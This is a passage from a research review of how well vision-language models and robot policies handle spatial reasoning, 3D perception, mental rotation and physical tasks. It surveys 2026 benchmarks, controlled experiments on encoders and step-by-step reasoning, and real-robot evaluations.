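Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any of the other five systems that Rasheed and colleagues compared. Astra led the next best system by 12 points in 3D and multi-view reasoning, so it might score considerably higher than 58% on Li and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark therefore shows a large weakness in widely used models of 2026, but we can't tell from it whether the strongest model has the same weakness.

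### Moving scenes and human intentions

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduces EscherVerse, a benchmark of 8,000 questions about real videos of people and moving objects. For example, a model may have to say where a golf ball ends up relative to a particular person, or which way a surfer is facing. Some questions require the model to infer what someone is trying to do and what will happen next.

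The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%. Eleven trained annotators each answered all 8,000 questions and averaged 90.6%, with scores ranging from 84.8% to 95.1%. The large number of answers makes this one of the firmer human baselines in the field, but the annotators were not a representative sample of adults, and their training covered common mistakes in this kind of question. Even with this training, the best and worst annotators differed by about ten points, far more than the 0.2 points between Astra and people in 2D spatial reasoning.

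Part of the gap may come from how Gu and colleagues showed the videos. Each model received 16 still frames, evenly spaced through the clip, while the annotators seem to have watched the clip itself. In a 30-second video, 16 frames are about two seconds apart, and a golf ball can travel a long way in that time. Missing frames are unlikely to explain the whole 33-point gap, because most models tested on simpler questions about the same frames did much better.

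A bias in the other direction is also possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to check the questions during construction, and the selection favoured questions on which strong models agreed. This may have removed some questions that Gemini would have got wrong. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also from 2025, so EscherVerse is weaker evidence of how well models perform now. On 3D grounding, for example, Astra now scores 27 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

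### Maps and editing

Astra appears in *GeoSpatialBench*, a benchmark of city maps that Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Spatial Gap*. They took roads, buildings and other features from six cities and wrote 4,200 questions about 28 kinds of spatial relation, such as whether two areas touch or how far apart two buildings are. Another 4,200 tasks require the model to change the map, for example by moving a building until it is between 8 and 22 metres from another. Each scene exists in two forms, a list of coordinates and a picture drawn from them.

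| Model | Questions, from coordinates | Questions, from a picture | Edits, from coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.4% | 60.6% | 97.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.5% | 51.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 47.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.5% | 38.4% | 54.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.3% | 27.6% | 19.5% |

When given coordinates, Astra makes almost no mistakes about distance, direction or shape. Its score of 96.4% understates this, because 150 of the 4,200 questions depend on which road passes over which, and the coordinates don't include that. A model that got those 150 wrong and every other question right would score 96.43%, and Astra scored 96.36%.

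With only a picture, Astra gets nearly 40% of the questions wrong. Some of those errors may be unavoidable. A distance counts as correct only if it is within one metre, and the pictures are 1,536 pixels wide. If a picture covered three kilometres, each pixel would be about two metres across, and nobody could reliably measure to within one metre. Ren and colleagues report no human score, so it's unclear how much of the 36-point drop comes from poor vision and how much from the picture's resolution. When Astra could choose from four answers, the drop was smaller, from 96.6% with coordinates to 73.1% with pictures.

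Models can be much worse at creating a spatial relation than at recognising it. Given coordinates and four options, the nine models failed on average only 7.3% of the time to recognise that two features touch. When they had to edit a map so that two features touched, they failed 71.2% of the time. For relations of direction, the failure rates for recognising and editing were almost the same. Unlike the models overall, Astra did slightly better on edits than on questions.

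### Building and planning

*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tests whether models can produce finished constructions and plans. Its 22 tasks include building a hollow half-sphere from Lego bricks, reshaping ground so that rain collects in the right places, and ordering a series of explosions to create flat land. A program or simulation checks nearly every answer, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than in a multiple-choice test.

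Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 tied at 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34.9%. All three did best on compact geometry problems, worse on constructions and worst on plans. Many of the wrong answers were sensible at each point but broke a rule that applied to the whole. In one problem, the model had to place two lines to divide a square into particular shapes. Its lines were valid, but they produced a four-sided shape instead of the required five-sided one.

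Running code and searching the web raised Gemini's score to 66.4% and GPT-5.2's to 64.4%, though they did worse on some tasks. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.2 also improved on the compact problems, from 4% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 76% with 32,768, but doubling the limit again brought no further gain. The benchmark has no human score, and most people would probably struggle to list the exact position of every brick in a Lego dome, so the 57.6% score doesn't show a failure to reach human level.

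### What a score can hide

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the wording or the answer options alone. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite an analysis of MMMU, a popular benchmark of university-level questions with images, which found that 42.9% of the questions didn't need the image. Careful benchmark designers therefore also report what a model would score by guessing or by always giving the most common answer. Giving the model the questions without the images would be a stricter check.

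Training on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise a model's score without improving the underlying ability much. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on questions that their program had generated from other rooms. Its score on SpaceCast-Bench rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above all the much larger models, including Google's. Its average on six other spatial benchmarks rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, and its score on one of them fell slightly. The model had learned something general, but about six-sevenths of the improvement did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

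Six models that other researchers had built specifically for spatial tasks also did poorly in Li and colleagues' tests, scoring between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to guessing. Rasheed and colleagues use one of them, Cambrian-S-7B, as a reference model for video understanding. These results bear on the perception argument's third premise, that more training of the same kind won't fix the problem, because they show that narrow training often fails to carry over to new tasks. But Astra's results suggest that the best general models can still improve quickly.

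An average can also give two very different models the same score. In Vira and Harris's results, Gemini and GPT-5.2 tie at 57.6%, but Gemini scores 96% at packing boxes and GPT-5.2 scores 33%. GPT-5.2 scores 100% at dividing a grid into rectangles according to number clues, and Gemini scores 33%. Both score zero at levelling terrain. The average also depends on how many versions of each task the benchmark contains. One task about fitting pipes into a loop has 40 versions, so it counts for more than all four planning tasks together, which have 39. If every task counted equally, Gemini would score 51.9% and GPT-5.2 50.9%.

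A small difference in accuracy per question can become a large one in real work, which usually takes many steps. Suppose a job needs ten judgements about a three-dimensional scene, and one mistake ruins the result. All ten would be right 54% of the time at the human accuracy of 94.1%, and 33% of the time at Astra's 89.6%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody checks the work. People often catch their own mistakes, such as noticing that a shelf won't fit before they drill the holes, but a test made of single questions doesn't measure whether a model would do the same.

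## Experiments on why spatial reasoning fails

A model can score low on a spatial benchmark for several reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which. The vision encoder may lose information about where things are, the model may code positions badly, or the language model may not use the encoder's output. The training data may contain too few spatial problems, or the model may be unable to work out how an object looks from another side. The perception argument holds only if more training can't remove the cause. The most useful experiments therefore change one factor and hold the others fixed.

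### The image encoder and the coding of position

Many vision encoders, including the widely used CLIP, learn by matching whole pictures to captions. Captions usually name objects without saying exactly where they are, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve precise positions.

A patch's position in the picture can also get lost when software puts the patches in a single line for the language model. In the 24-by-24 grid described earlier, a patch comes 24 places after the one directly above it. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are neighbours in the line, although they are at opposite edges of the picture. Two-dimensional position coding avoids this by giving each patch a row number and a column number.

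In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), Alam, Murali and colleagues tested both explanations on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. They kept the language model and training recipe the same, replaced CLIP with one of three other encoders, and trained each version with and without two-dimensional (2D) coding. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Version | MMVP | CV-Bench 2D | TallyQA | GQA | VSR | TopViewRS | CountBenchQA |
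|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CLIP) | 57.7 | 49.0 | 70.7 | 33.2 | 55.8 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CLIP + 2D | 51.3 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 34.4 | 57.2 | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 43.3 | 41.2 | 67.2 | 25.6 | 54.9 | 34.9 | 58.1 |
| SigLIP + 2D | 50.7 | 42.5 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 68.4 | 24.0 | 52.7 | 37.1 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2 + 2D | 48.0 | 41.5 | 64.6 | 34.6 | 56.5 | 33.0 | 40.2 |
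| AIMv2 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 73.9 |
| AIMv2 + 2D | 56.0 | 43.2 | 69.0 | 32.3 | 60.3 | 33.8 | 71.9 |

Changing only the encoder improved counting on CountBenchQA, where AIMv2 gained 27 points. Of the other 18 scores, 16 fell and two rose by less than half a point. The original model still scores best on MMVP, CV-Bench 2D and TopViewRS, although the paper's text reports AIMv2 as the best on CV-Bench 2D.

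Adding 2D coding lowered 17 of 28 scores, including every score on the two counting benchmarks, TallyQA and CountBenchQA. It raised all four scores on VSR, which tests whether models can tell if statements about the positions of objects are true, but the best version reached only 60.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that 2D coding improves results on several benchmarks, but the table contains more losses than gains.

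*Beyond Semantics* (2025) suggests one reason better position coding may achieve so little. The numbers that describe a patch's content can be so large that they obscure the signal for its position. Scaling those numbers down improved spatial reasoning in the paper's experiments.

Neither change brought LLaVA close to better models of similar size. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1% on VSR in the same tests, 33 points above the original LLaVA, while the best modified LLaVA gained less than five points. Qwen2.5-VL differs from LLaVA in data, training and design, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of its lead. Alam and colleagues also shrank every training image to 256 × 256 pixels, and they say the effect of resolution needs a separate test.

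### Whether the language model uses the image

A language model can fail to use an answer that is in the picture and that the encoder has preserved. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests this with BedBench, a benchmark of computer-generated objects. In the hardest task for models, the model is given two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and has to count the blocks of each colour. An answer is correct only if every count is right. Of 30 volunteers, each given one object, 28 (93.3%) answered correctly. The best of 16 models got 7.2% right.

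The researchers looked more closely at one of those models, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 3.0%. They trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read the counts from the numbers that enter the language model. The probe got every count right for 65.0% of the objects, so the encoder had preserved most of the information, but the language model had failed to use it.

That comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on 800 similar objects but did not train Qwen3.5-27B on any. They then trained the model's language part on the same 800 objects and left the encoder unchanged. The model's score rose to 68.6%, slightly above the probe's. This is good evidence that the original failure came from a lack of training.

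Other versions of the task rule out simpler explanations. Asking about one colour at a time hardly changed the accuracy of individual counts, so the long answer format wasn't the problem. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.4% when the same blocks were laid out as separate flat tiles, or 89.8% if confusing gold with yellow didn't count as a mistake. It could count the blocks and mostly name their colours, but it had trouble when the blocks formed a solid object seen from two sides.

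Even after training, the model had not learned to use its counts to answer other questions. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%.

Other evidence also suggests that models rely too little on pictures. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, cites work in which shuffling the patches of an image changed models' answers relatively little. It also cites maze and map tests in which language models given a written description did better than vision-language models given the same information as a picture. Relying too little on pictures may also partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scores lower on city maps when it gets pictures instead of coordinates.

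### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps can make a model's spatial answers worse, although it improves answers in mathematics. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. One of the largest drops was from 83.8% to 76.1%, on questions about three-dimensional scenes, while scores on two benchmarks rose slightly.

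The study also covered eight models that other developers had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason. Seven did worse than the original model did when it answered directly. Six improved when told to skip the reasoning, though by less than two points each.

To find out why spatial reasoning fails, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain grey rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly and 43% of the time when reasoning first. One of the models trained to reason chose it only 6% of the time. Another of these models, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey rectangle and gave its coordinates. In its written steps, the model had relied on what is typical of scenes with caves and trees.

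Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, looked for the cause inside ten open models. They built on *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which found that models attach an object's location to the word for that object. The experiment worked roughly like this:

1. Show the model many pictures and record its internal numbers at the word for the object, such as "dog".
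2. Average those numbers separately for objects in each quarter of the picture.
3. Subtract the average for the top left from the average for the bottom right.
4. Add a multiple of that difference while the model looks at a dog in the top left, and see whether its answer changes to "bottom right".

When the prompt asked for only a letter, this change shifted the answers of all ten models more than a random change of the same size did. The immediate effect almost disappeared in eight of them when the prompt said "Let's think step by step", but returned in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object. Both of these prompts produce intermediate text, so intermediate text alone does not remove the effect.

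In some models, the same change still lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points after they had written out their reasoning, so the location signal must have reached the answer by a later route. Wang and Xu also found that in one model, the change strongly affected the immediate answer but didn't affect accuracy over a full response.

### Why more reasoning helps GPT-6 Astra

Rasheed and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-6 Astra, whose score on two-dimensional spatial reasoning rose to the human level with more reasoning effort. Both findings could be true of the same model, because Rasheed and colleagues compared a little reasoning with a lot, while Kancheti and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers.

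Size alone doesn't explain the difference well. Reasoning lowered accuracy in open models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, and it didn't help GPT-5, which scored 69.0% with reasoning and 69.7% without. Across five OpenAI models, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.5. Kancheti and colleagues noticed that these models wrote much shorter reasoning, about 350 characters for GPT-5-mini compared with 3,600 for one open model, and seldom repeated themselves. This suggests that the difference comes from training, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI trains its models.

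In the BedBench experiments, the effect of more reasoning depended on the task. When two open models reasoned more, with no change in size or training, their average score on counting the colours in an object rose from 49.0% to 59.2%, but their average score on counting its blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8%. Listing colours is easy to do in words, while counting blocks requires working out how two views fit together. Of the 44 written solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the picture.

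Longer reasoning may therefore help a model that has read the picture correctly but add to the errors of one that has misread it. This would fit the results of Astra, which reads scenes more accurately than its competitors. It would also fit GPT-5.2's large gains from longer reasoning on Vira and Harris's compact geometry problems, many of which need little perception.

### Turning an object in the mind

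People can often tell whether two pictures show the same object by imagining the object turning. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, tested this ability in language models with 40 problems. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the model must pick the one that is not the same stack seen from another side. Guessing would get a third of the problems right.

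Hayashi and Hirata also gave GPT-5.2 a program that could rotate the objects and return pictures of them, so the model didn't have to work out the rotations itself.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without the program | 50.0% |
| Turning the objects a little at a time | 50–62.5% |
| With a hint to view each object from all round | 52.5% |
| With a command that resets objects to a standard position | 85–97.5% |
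| People, from an earlier study | 79.2% |

After a reset, matching objects look identical, so the task becomes comparing two flat pictures. GPT-5.2 did this well but had trouble working out how two different views of an object were related, even when it could request unlimited views.

The full-circle result is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty pictures around a circle are 18 degrees apart, so the closest one can be up to 9 degrees from the view the model needs, or up to 30 degrees with six pictures. Hayashi and Hirata ran this condition only once, with 40 problems, so the whole range from 50% to 62.5% is a difference of five answers.

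In a simpler test, GPT-5.2 received two pictures of an object, one before and one after a 15-degree turn, and had to name the direction of the turn. It was right for one of the six directions. When the object had turned down, the model answered "up" and gave as its reason that the top was visible.

VGGT, a specialist model trained to work out camera positions from pictures, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of pictures. GPT-5.2 found it for 14, even though it could turn the object and check the result up to 12 times. VGGT is also a transformer, so Hayashi and Hirata conclude that this architecture can learn geometry and that general models probably fail because of how they are trained. VGGT's mistakes support this conclusion, because it was correct on every turn to the left or right but failed on most sideways tilts of more than 30 degrees, which are rare in the upright photographs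 it was trained on.

### Attempts at repair

Training on spatial problems produces the largest gains, and a program can easily generate the examples. But the gains are narrow. The block-counting model failed to name the most common colour, and the small model that Li and colleagues trained on spatial questions improved little on other benchmarks. ViGoRL and TreeVGR, two of the eight models in Kancheti and colleagues' study, had special spatial training but scored 1.6 to 2 points below the model they were built from.

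Another approach lets a model reason with blends of words. A model that writes out its steps has to choose one word at a time. If it gives "on" a 60% probability and "in front of" 40%, it may write "on" and base the rest of its reasoning on that choice. In *Soft Spatial Reasoning*, Sultan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) let the model carry forward a 60:40 blend of the two instead. A small controller sets how much to blend at each step.

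Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with blended reasoning on the benchmark OmniSpatial raised its score from 43.9% to 49.7%. The same training with ordinary written reasoning raised it to 45.9%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from blending. People score 92.6% on OmniSpatial. The model trained with blending also gained 3.9 and 4.5 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The training takes a fair amount of compute because the model has to attempt every question eight times in each of two passes.

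These blended states consist of words. LVR instead keeps and refines image-like states while it reasons. It scored 41.9% on OmniSpatial in the same comparison. On MindCube, which tests how well a model combines limited views of a scene, it scored 29.5%, below the 32.4% expected from guessing. Sultan and colleagues did not use the same underlying model for every system, so their comparison doesn't show that image-like states are worse than words, but it also gives no evidence that they solve the problem. In *Vision-Language Memory for Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) add a lasting memory of the three-dimensional scene to a model that processes video. They report that it outperformed other video models on several benchmarks.

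Rasheed and colleagues report that using specialist models can also greatly improve Astra's ability to find objects in satellite images. The form of the specialist model's output probably matters. GPT-5.2 gained little from a program that returned more pictures, while the block-counting model did far better when it received the counts as text. A tool that returns angles, distances or coordinates is therefore likely to help more than one that returns another view. Even a good specialist model can mislead the general model, though, since VGGT was wrong on almost half of the rotation pairs.

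### Training or architecture

Lack of training is the best-supported cause of these failures. It explains why models fail to count blocks, since training on 800 examples removed most of that failure without any change to the architecture. VGGT's success makes it a likely cause of the failure to judge rotations too. Poor use of the image also seems to be largely a training problem, because the right prompt or a little training can bring out information the model already has.

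The evidence that the encoder causes these failures is mixed. Qwen3.5-27B's encoder kept enough detail for the probe to count the blocks in 65% of objects, but it may have lost the detail needed for the others. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* traces some location errors in weaker models to the encoder. Developers can replace an encoder or train it differently, so even a bad one wouldn't limit AI systems in general. The LLaVA experiment shows only that replacing the encoder without changing the data is not enough.

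Reasoning in single words is the strongest candidate for an architectural limit, because blending words helped when the training was the same. But blending gained only about four points, and the model remained 43 points behind people. The inconsistency between a model's counts and its other answers is harder to interpret. It could mean that these models don't build one shared description of a scene, as LeCun and other supporters of world models would expect. It could also mean that nobody had trained this model on both questions together. BedBench proposes training models on many related tasks and penalising contradictory answers. Contradictions that persisted after a great deal of such training would be much better evidence of an architectural limit.

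The perception argument's third premise is that more training of the same kind won't fix the problem. These experiments make that plausible for training on ordinary captions and mathematical reasoning. They don't support it for training on spatial problems, but they also don't show that such training produces a general spatial ability.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 4 billion to 72 billion weights, because researchers can't inspect or alter the insides of proprietary ones. A small model's successes are good evidence about larger models, and much better evidence than its failures. If a model with 27 billion weights can learn to count blocks from 800 examples, a frontier model probably can too, but a larger or better-trained model may not share a small model's failures.

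Some failures also occur in large proprietary models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that scored 7.2% or less at counting coloured blocks, and GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2 at turning objects with the program's help. Step-by-step reasoning, however, harmed OpenAI's models much less than the open ones.

Explanations of what happens inside a model are the least likely to hold for other models. Wang and Xu warn that models above 32 billion weights may behave differently, and they found differences even within the Qwen2.5-VL family. Step-by-step prompts left the location signal strong in the 7-billion-weight version but almost cancelled its immediate effect in the 32-billion-weight version. Of the controlled experiments described here, only the one on reasoning effort included GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, so the experiments can't explain the spatial mistakes it still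 makes.

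## Robots, touch and action in the physical world

A system can understand a scene and still fail to act in it. GPT-6 Astra scores within five points of people on questions about three-dimensional scenes. But when Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it and seven other systems on real robots for *RoboColosseum* in September and October 2026, none of the eight completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. Robots do much better at tasks they have practised, especially in places that people have arranged for them.

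### From camera images to movements

Most recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which add a component for predicting movements to a vision-language model. In simplified form, a VLA works in a repeating cycle:

1. The robot's cameras take pictures, often one from the wrist and one or more from fixed positions.
2. The vision-language part processes the pictures together with an instruction, such as "put the mug on the coaster".
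3. The action part combines the result with the robot's current joint positions and predicts a short sequence of target positions for every joint.
4. The motors carry out some or all of that sequence.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

The two-armed robot in Nguyen and colleagues' tests needs 14 numbers per step, for six joints and a gripper on each arm. Many VLAs produce these numbers by starting from random values and refining them, much as a diffusion model produces a picture. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a policy that predicts 50 steps of 23 numbers each, or 1,150 numbers in total, and carries out the first 32 steps before taking in new images. At 30 steps a second, such a robot would act on old images for about a second. Longer sequences leave more time for computing, but the robot then reacts later to changes such as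 a cup tipping over.

A general-purpose model such as Astra can also control a robot. Nguyen and colleagues mention two older methods, in which a language model either chooses from skills the robot has already learned or writes a program that calls the robot's controls.

### Why acting is harder than answering

When a robot makes a wrong movement, it changes the situation it has to deal with next, which doesn't happen when a system gives a wrong answer about a picture. Small errors also compound, as in the earlier example of ten judgements about a scene. If a job takes 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the robot completes the job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

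Recovering from mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the 99% policy also finishes the job about 90% of the time. But one mistake can also make another more likely. If a robot has practised only with upright cups and knocks one over, it faces a situation it has never seen.

Robots also have less time to respond. A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer a question, but a robot holding a slipping glass has to react in a fraction of a second. Training data are scarce too. People had already written most of the text that language models train on, but for many robot tasks someone has to steer a robot through the movements, usually by remote control, and then put everything back for the next attempt.

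### Tests in simulation

Simulators let researchers repeat a task thousands of times without breaking anything. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models on 760 tasks, including household chores, driving and 3D puzzles, in eight simulated environments. At each step the model receives one picture from its own viewpoint, without a map or distance readings, and replies with a command such as move, rotate, pick or place. It can take at most twice as many steps as a human's reference solution, plus ten.

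GPT-5 did best, completing 17.4% of the tasks, followed by Qwen-3.5 at 14.1%. Games raised these averages, and GPT-5 completed only 14.4% of the 655 physical tasks. On average, models completed 50.2% of tasks that required only handling nearby objects, but 4.2% of those that also required navigation. The best score for navigation alone was 8.6%, so moving around and finding things was a large part of the difficulty. Giving the models sharper pictures made little difference.

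Gao and colleagues did not test Astra, but Rasheed and colleagues tested it on navigation in simulated rooms. Each model had to get within one metre of a target using simple movement commands, again without a map. Astra succeeded 78% of the time, Qwen 3.8-Max 70% and the weakest of the six systems, Kimi K3, 48%. In one episode, obstacles blocked the way to a pillow. Astra backed up and found a way round, while the other five systems failed.

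The navigation test is evidently much easier than Gao and colleagues' physical tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% in the navigation test but completed only 9.2% of the physical tasks. These results therefore don't show that models improved from 17% to 78% within a few months.

Robots make other kinds of errors in long household tasks. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) compared three planning methods over 1,350 simulated episodes. The best method completed 45.3% of the tasks, although it did 71.7% of the work on average. The robots repeatedly put things in the wrong place or tried an action before the conditions for it were met, like someone reaching into a closed cupboard. Starting with accurate information about the home didn't always help.

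Simulation also leaves out much of what makes physical work hard. When a model in SpatialWorld gives the command "pick", the simulator does the grasping. *X2Real* (2026) notes that real trials include sensor noise, the physics of contact, control delays and the peculiarities of each robot. Simulators can imitate some of these effects, but *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) warns that even realistic simulators sometimes fail to predict how well a policy works in the real world. High scores in simulation therefore need to be confirmed in real trials. For instance, *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a small policy that succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

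### Real robots in unfamiliar places

Atreya and colleagues developed a way to compare robot policies fairly without identical test rooms. An evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task and runs two policies one after the other, without knowing which is which. In 2025 the team made 612 of these comparisons at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm.

Nguyen and colleagues used this approach on a much larger scale, with several types of robot. They made 5,699 comparisons among eight systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, parks, food courts and factories. Five of the systems were VLAs and three were general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). None of the eight had been trained on the particular tasks.

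Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The robots completed 30.7% of tasks rated 1 to 4 but only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. On the hardest tasks they met an average of 3.5% of the criteria for partial progress, so they usually failed near the start. Compounding errors can't be the main reason, because a robot whose errors built up over the task would often get halfway before failing.

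The general-purpose models did surprisingly well against the specialist VLAs. Of 901 comparisons between the two, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with 242 ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 12.1 percentage points ahead of its VLA opponents and Astra was 11.0 points ahead, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. This suggests that general knowledge and reasoning can help a model act, though they are far from enough to make it reliable.

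The study has no human baseline, but evaluators chose tasks they considered feasible, so people would probably have completed nearly all of them. Some of the researchers helped develop MolmoAct2, which did best among the VLAs in all six task categories. Blind testing reduces the risk of bias, but every VLA used on two of the robots had been trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have given that model an advantage.

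### After 100 demonstrations

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the VLAs learned from demonstrations. For each of 20 tasks, operators steered the robot through 100 demonstrations. Each policy trained on these and then attempted the task 25 times on its own. The table shows the average success rate over five tasks per robot.

| Policy | SO-101, a low-cost arm | Franka, a research arm | YAM, two arms | G1, a humanoid |
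|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, swept a table, opened a drawer and operated a microwave door almost without fail. Without practice it had ranked last of the five VLAs on the Franka arm, and with practice it ranked first. The ability to learn a task and the ability to manage without practice are evidently different.

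None of the five policies completed any of the humanoid's tasks, which included folding a towel and hanging up keys. On average, they met between 13% and 23% of the criteria for partial progress. The humanoid had different tasks from the other robots, so its body alone may not explain the failure.

Some robots failed only at the end of a task. MolmoAct2, for example, nearly closed a laptop lid in 24 of 25 attempts but shut it fully in only seven. G0.5 touched and lowered the lid every time, but in 24 attempts it lowered the lid less than halfway. Evaluators stopped two policies early for safety, one of them after a single attempt at opening a drawer.

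These results are a partial answer to Dettmers, who argues that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. If each demonstration takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, 100 take a little over three hours, which is not long for a task that a robot will repeat for years. But operators recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the success rates don't show that the skills transfer to other robots or places. A household robot would need thousands of skills that work in unfamiliar homes, and collecting such varied data could still be very expensive.

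### Speed and human help

A robot can complete a task and still be too slow to be useful. PhAIL's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation from a public leaderboard for robot policies, reports results for four vision-language-action models that moved items from one box to another. In April 2026 the best one worked at 5% of a person's rate and needed human help about every four minutes. If a person moves 600 items an hour, that robot moves 30 and needs help about once every two items. PhAIL ran each model hundreds of times, with operators who didn't know which one they were testing.

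In *Where Autonomy Works*, an independent review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) say robots usually work 3 to 10 times slower than people. They consider speed a smaller problem than transfer, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours, which is close to a normal shift, while one working at a tenth does only two hours' worth. In a home, slowness matters less if the robot works while everyone is out.

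Rivière and Denain found that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence's models had done both in unfamiliar homes, which was rare. On the company's "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as turning a key, the average success rate was about 52%, and most of these tasks had needed less than nine hours of specially collected data. Their review leaves out remotely operated robots. Company videos of such robots show what the hardware can do but provide very little evidence about the robot's policy.

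Robots that repeat one task can make up for slow movements by working without breaks. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot that takes longer per piece than a person. In a projection over an eight-hour shift, the robot overtakes the worker after about an hour because the worker takes breaks. Someone still has to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes.

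### Touch, smell and taste

Cameras miss some of the information a robot needs to hold an object. To lift a 300-gram glass between two fingers, friction has to support its weight of 2.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 2.9 / (2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the glass. If μ is 0.5 when the glass is dry, each finger needs 2.9 newtons, and if it falls to 0.2 when the glass is wet, each needs 7.4. A picture may not show whether the glass is slippery, and pressing too hard might break it.

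A force sensor in a robot's wrist measures the total push or twist on the hand, while pressure pads show where on a fingertip the contact is. Some fingertips contain a tiny camera that records how an object dents and stretches a soft gel in front of it. Sideways stretching or vibration can show that the object has begun to slip.

Some robots manage difficult contact without force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robot inserted and turned a key this way, though it took about five times as long as a person. Companies still use force sensing where they need reliable results. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that Flexiv Robotics' arms combine sight and force sensing to plug memory cards into servers, and that a Shanghai factory already uses the arms.

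Neither case shows how much touch contributed, because the robots also differ in their hardware and training. Measuring that would require running the same policy with and without its touch readings. PhAIL ran a similar test for sight, and GR00T did 22 percentage points worse with a camera blocked. People with numbed fingertips find it much harder to adjust their grip to a slippery surface, even when they can see the object. The standard robots in Nguyen and colleagues' study have cameras but no listed touch sensors, so adding touch might raise some of the low scores.

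Machine smell and taste are much narrower. An electronic nose combines several gas sensors, each of which reacts to many substances, with software that recognises the overall pattern. Electronic tongues do the same for liquids. These devices can sort samples similar to those they trained on, for example by freshness, but humidity and ageing change their readings. They can't yet identify an unexpected smell the way a cook can. This limitation matters most under broad definitions of AGI like Dettmers's.

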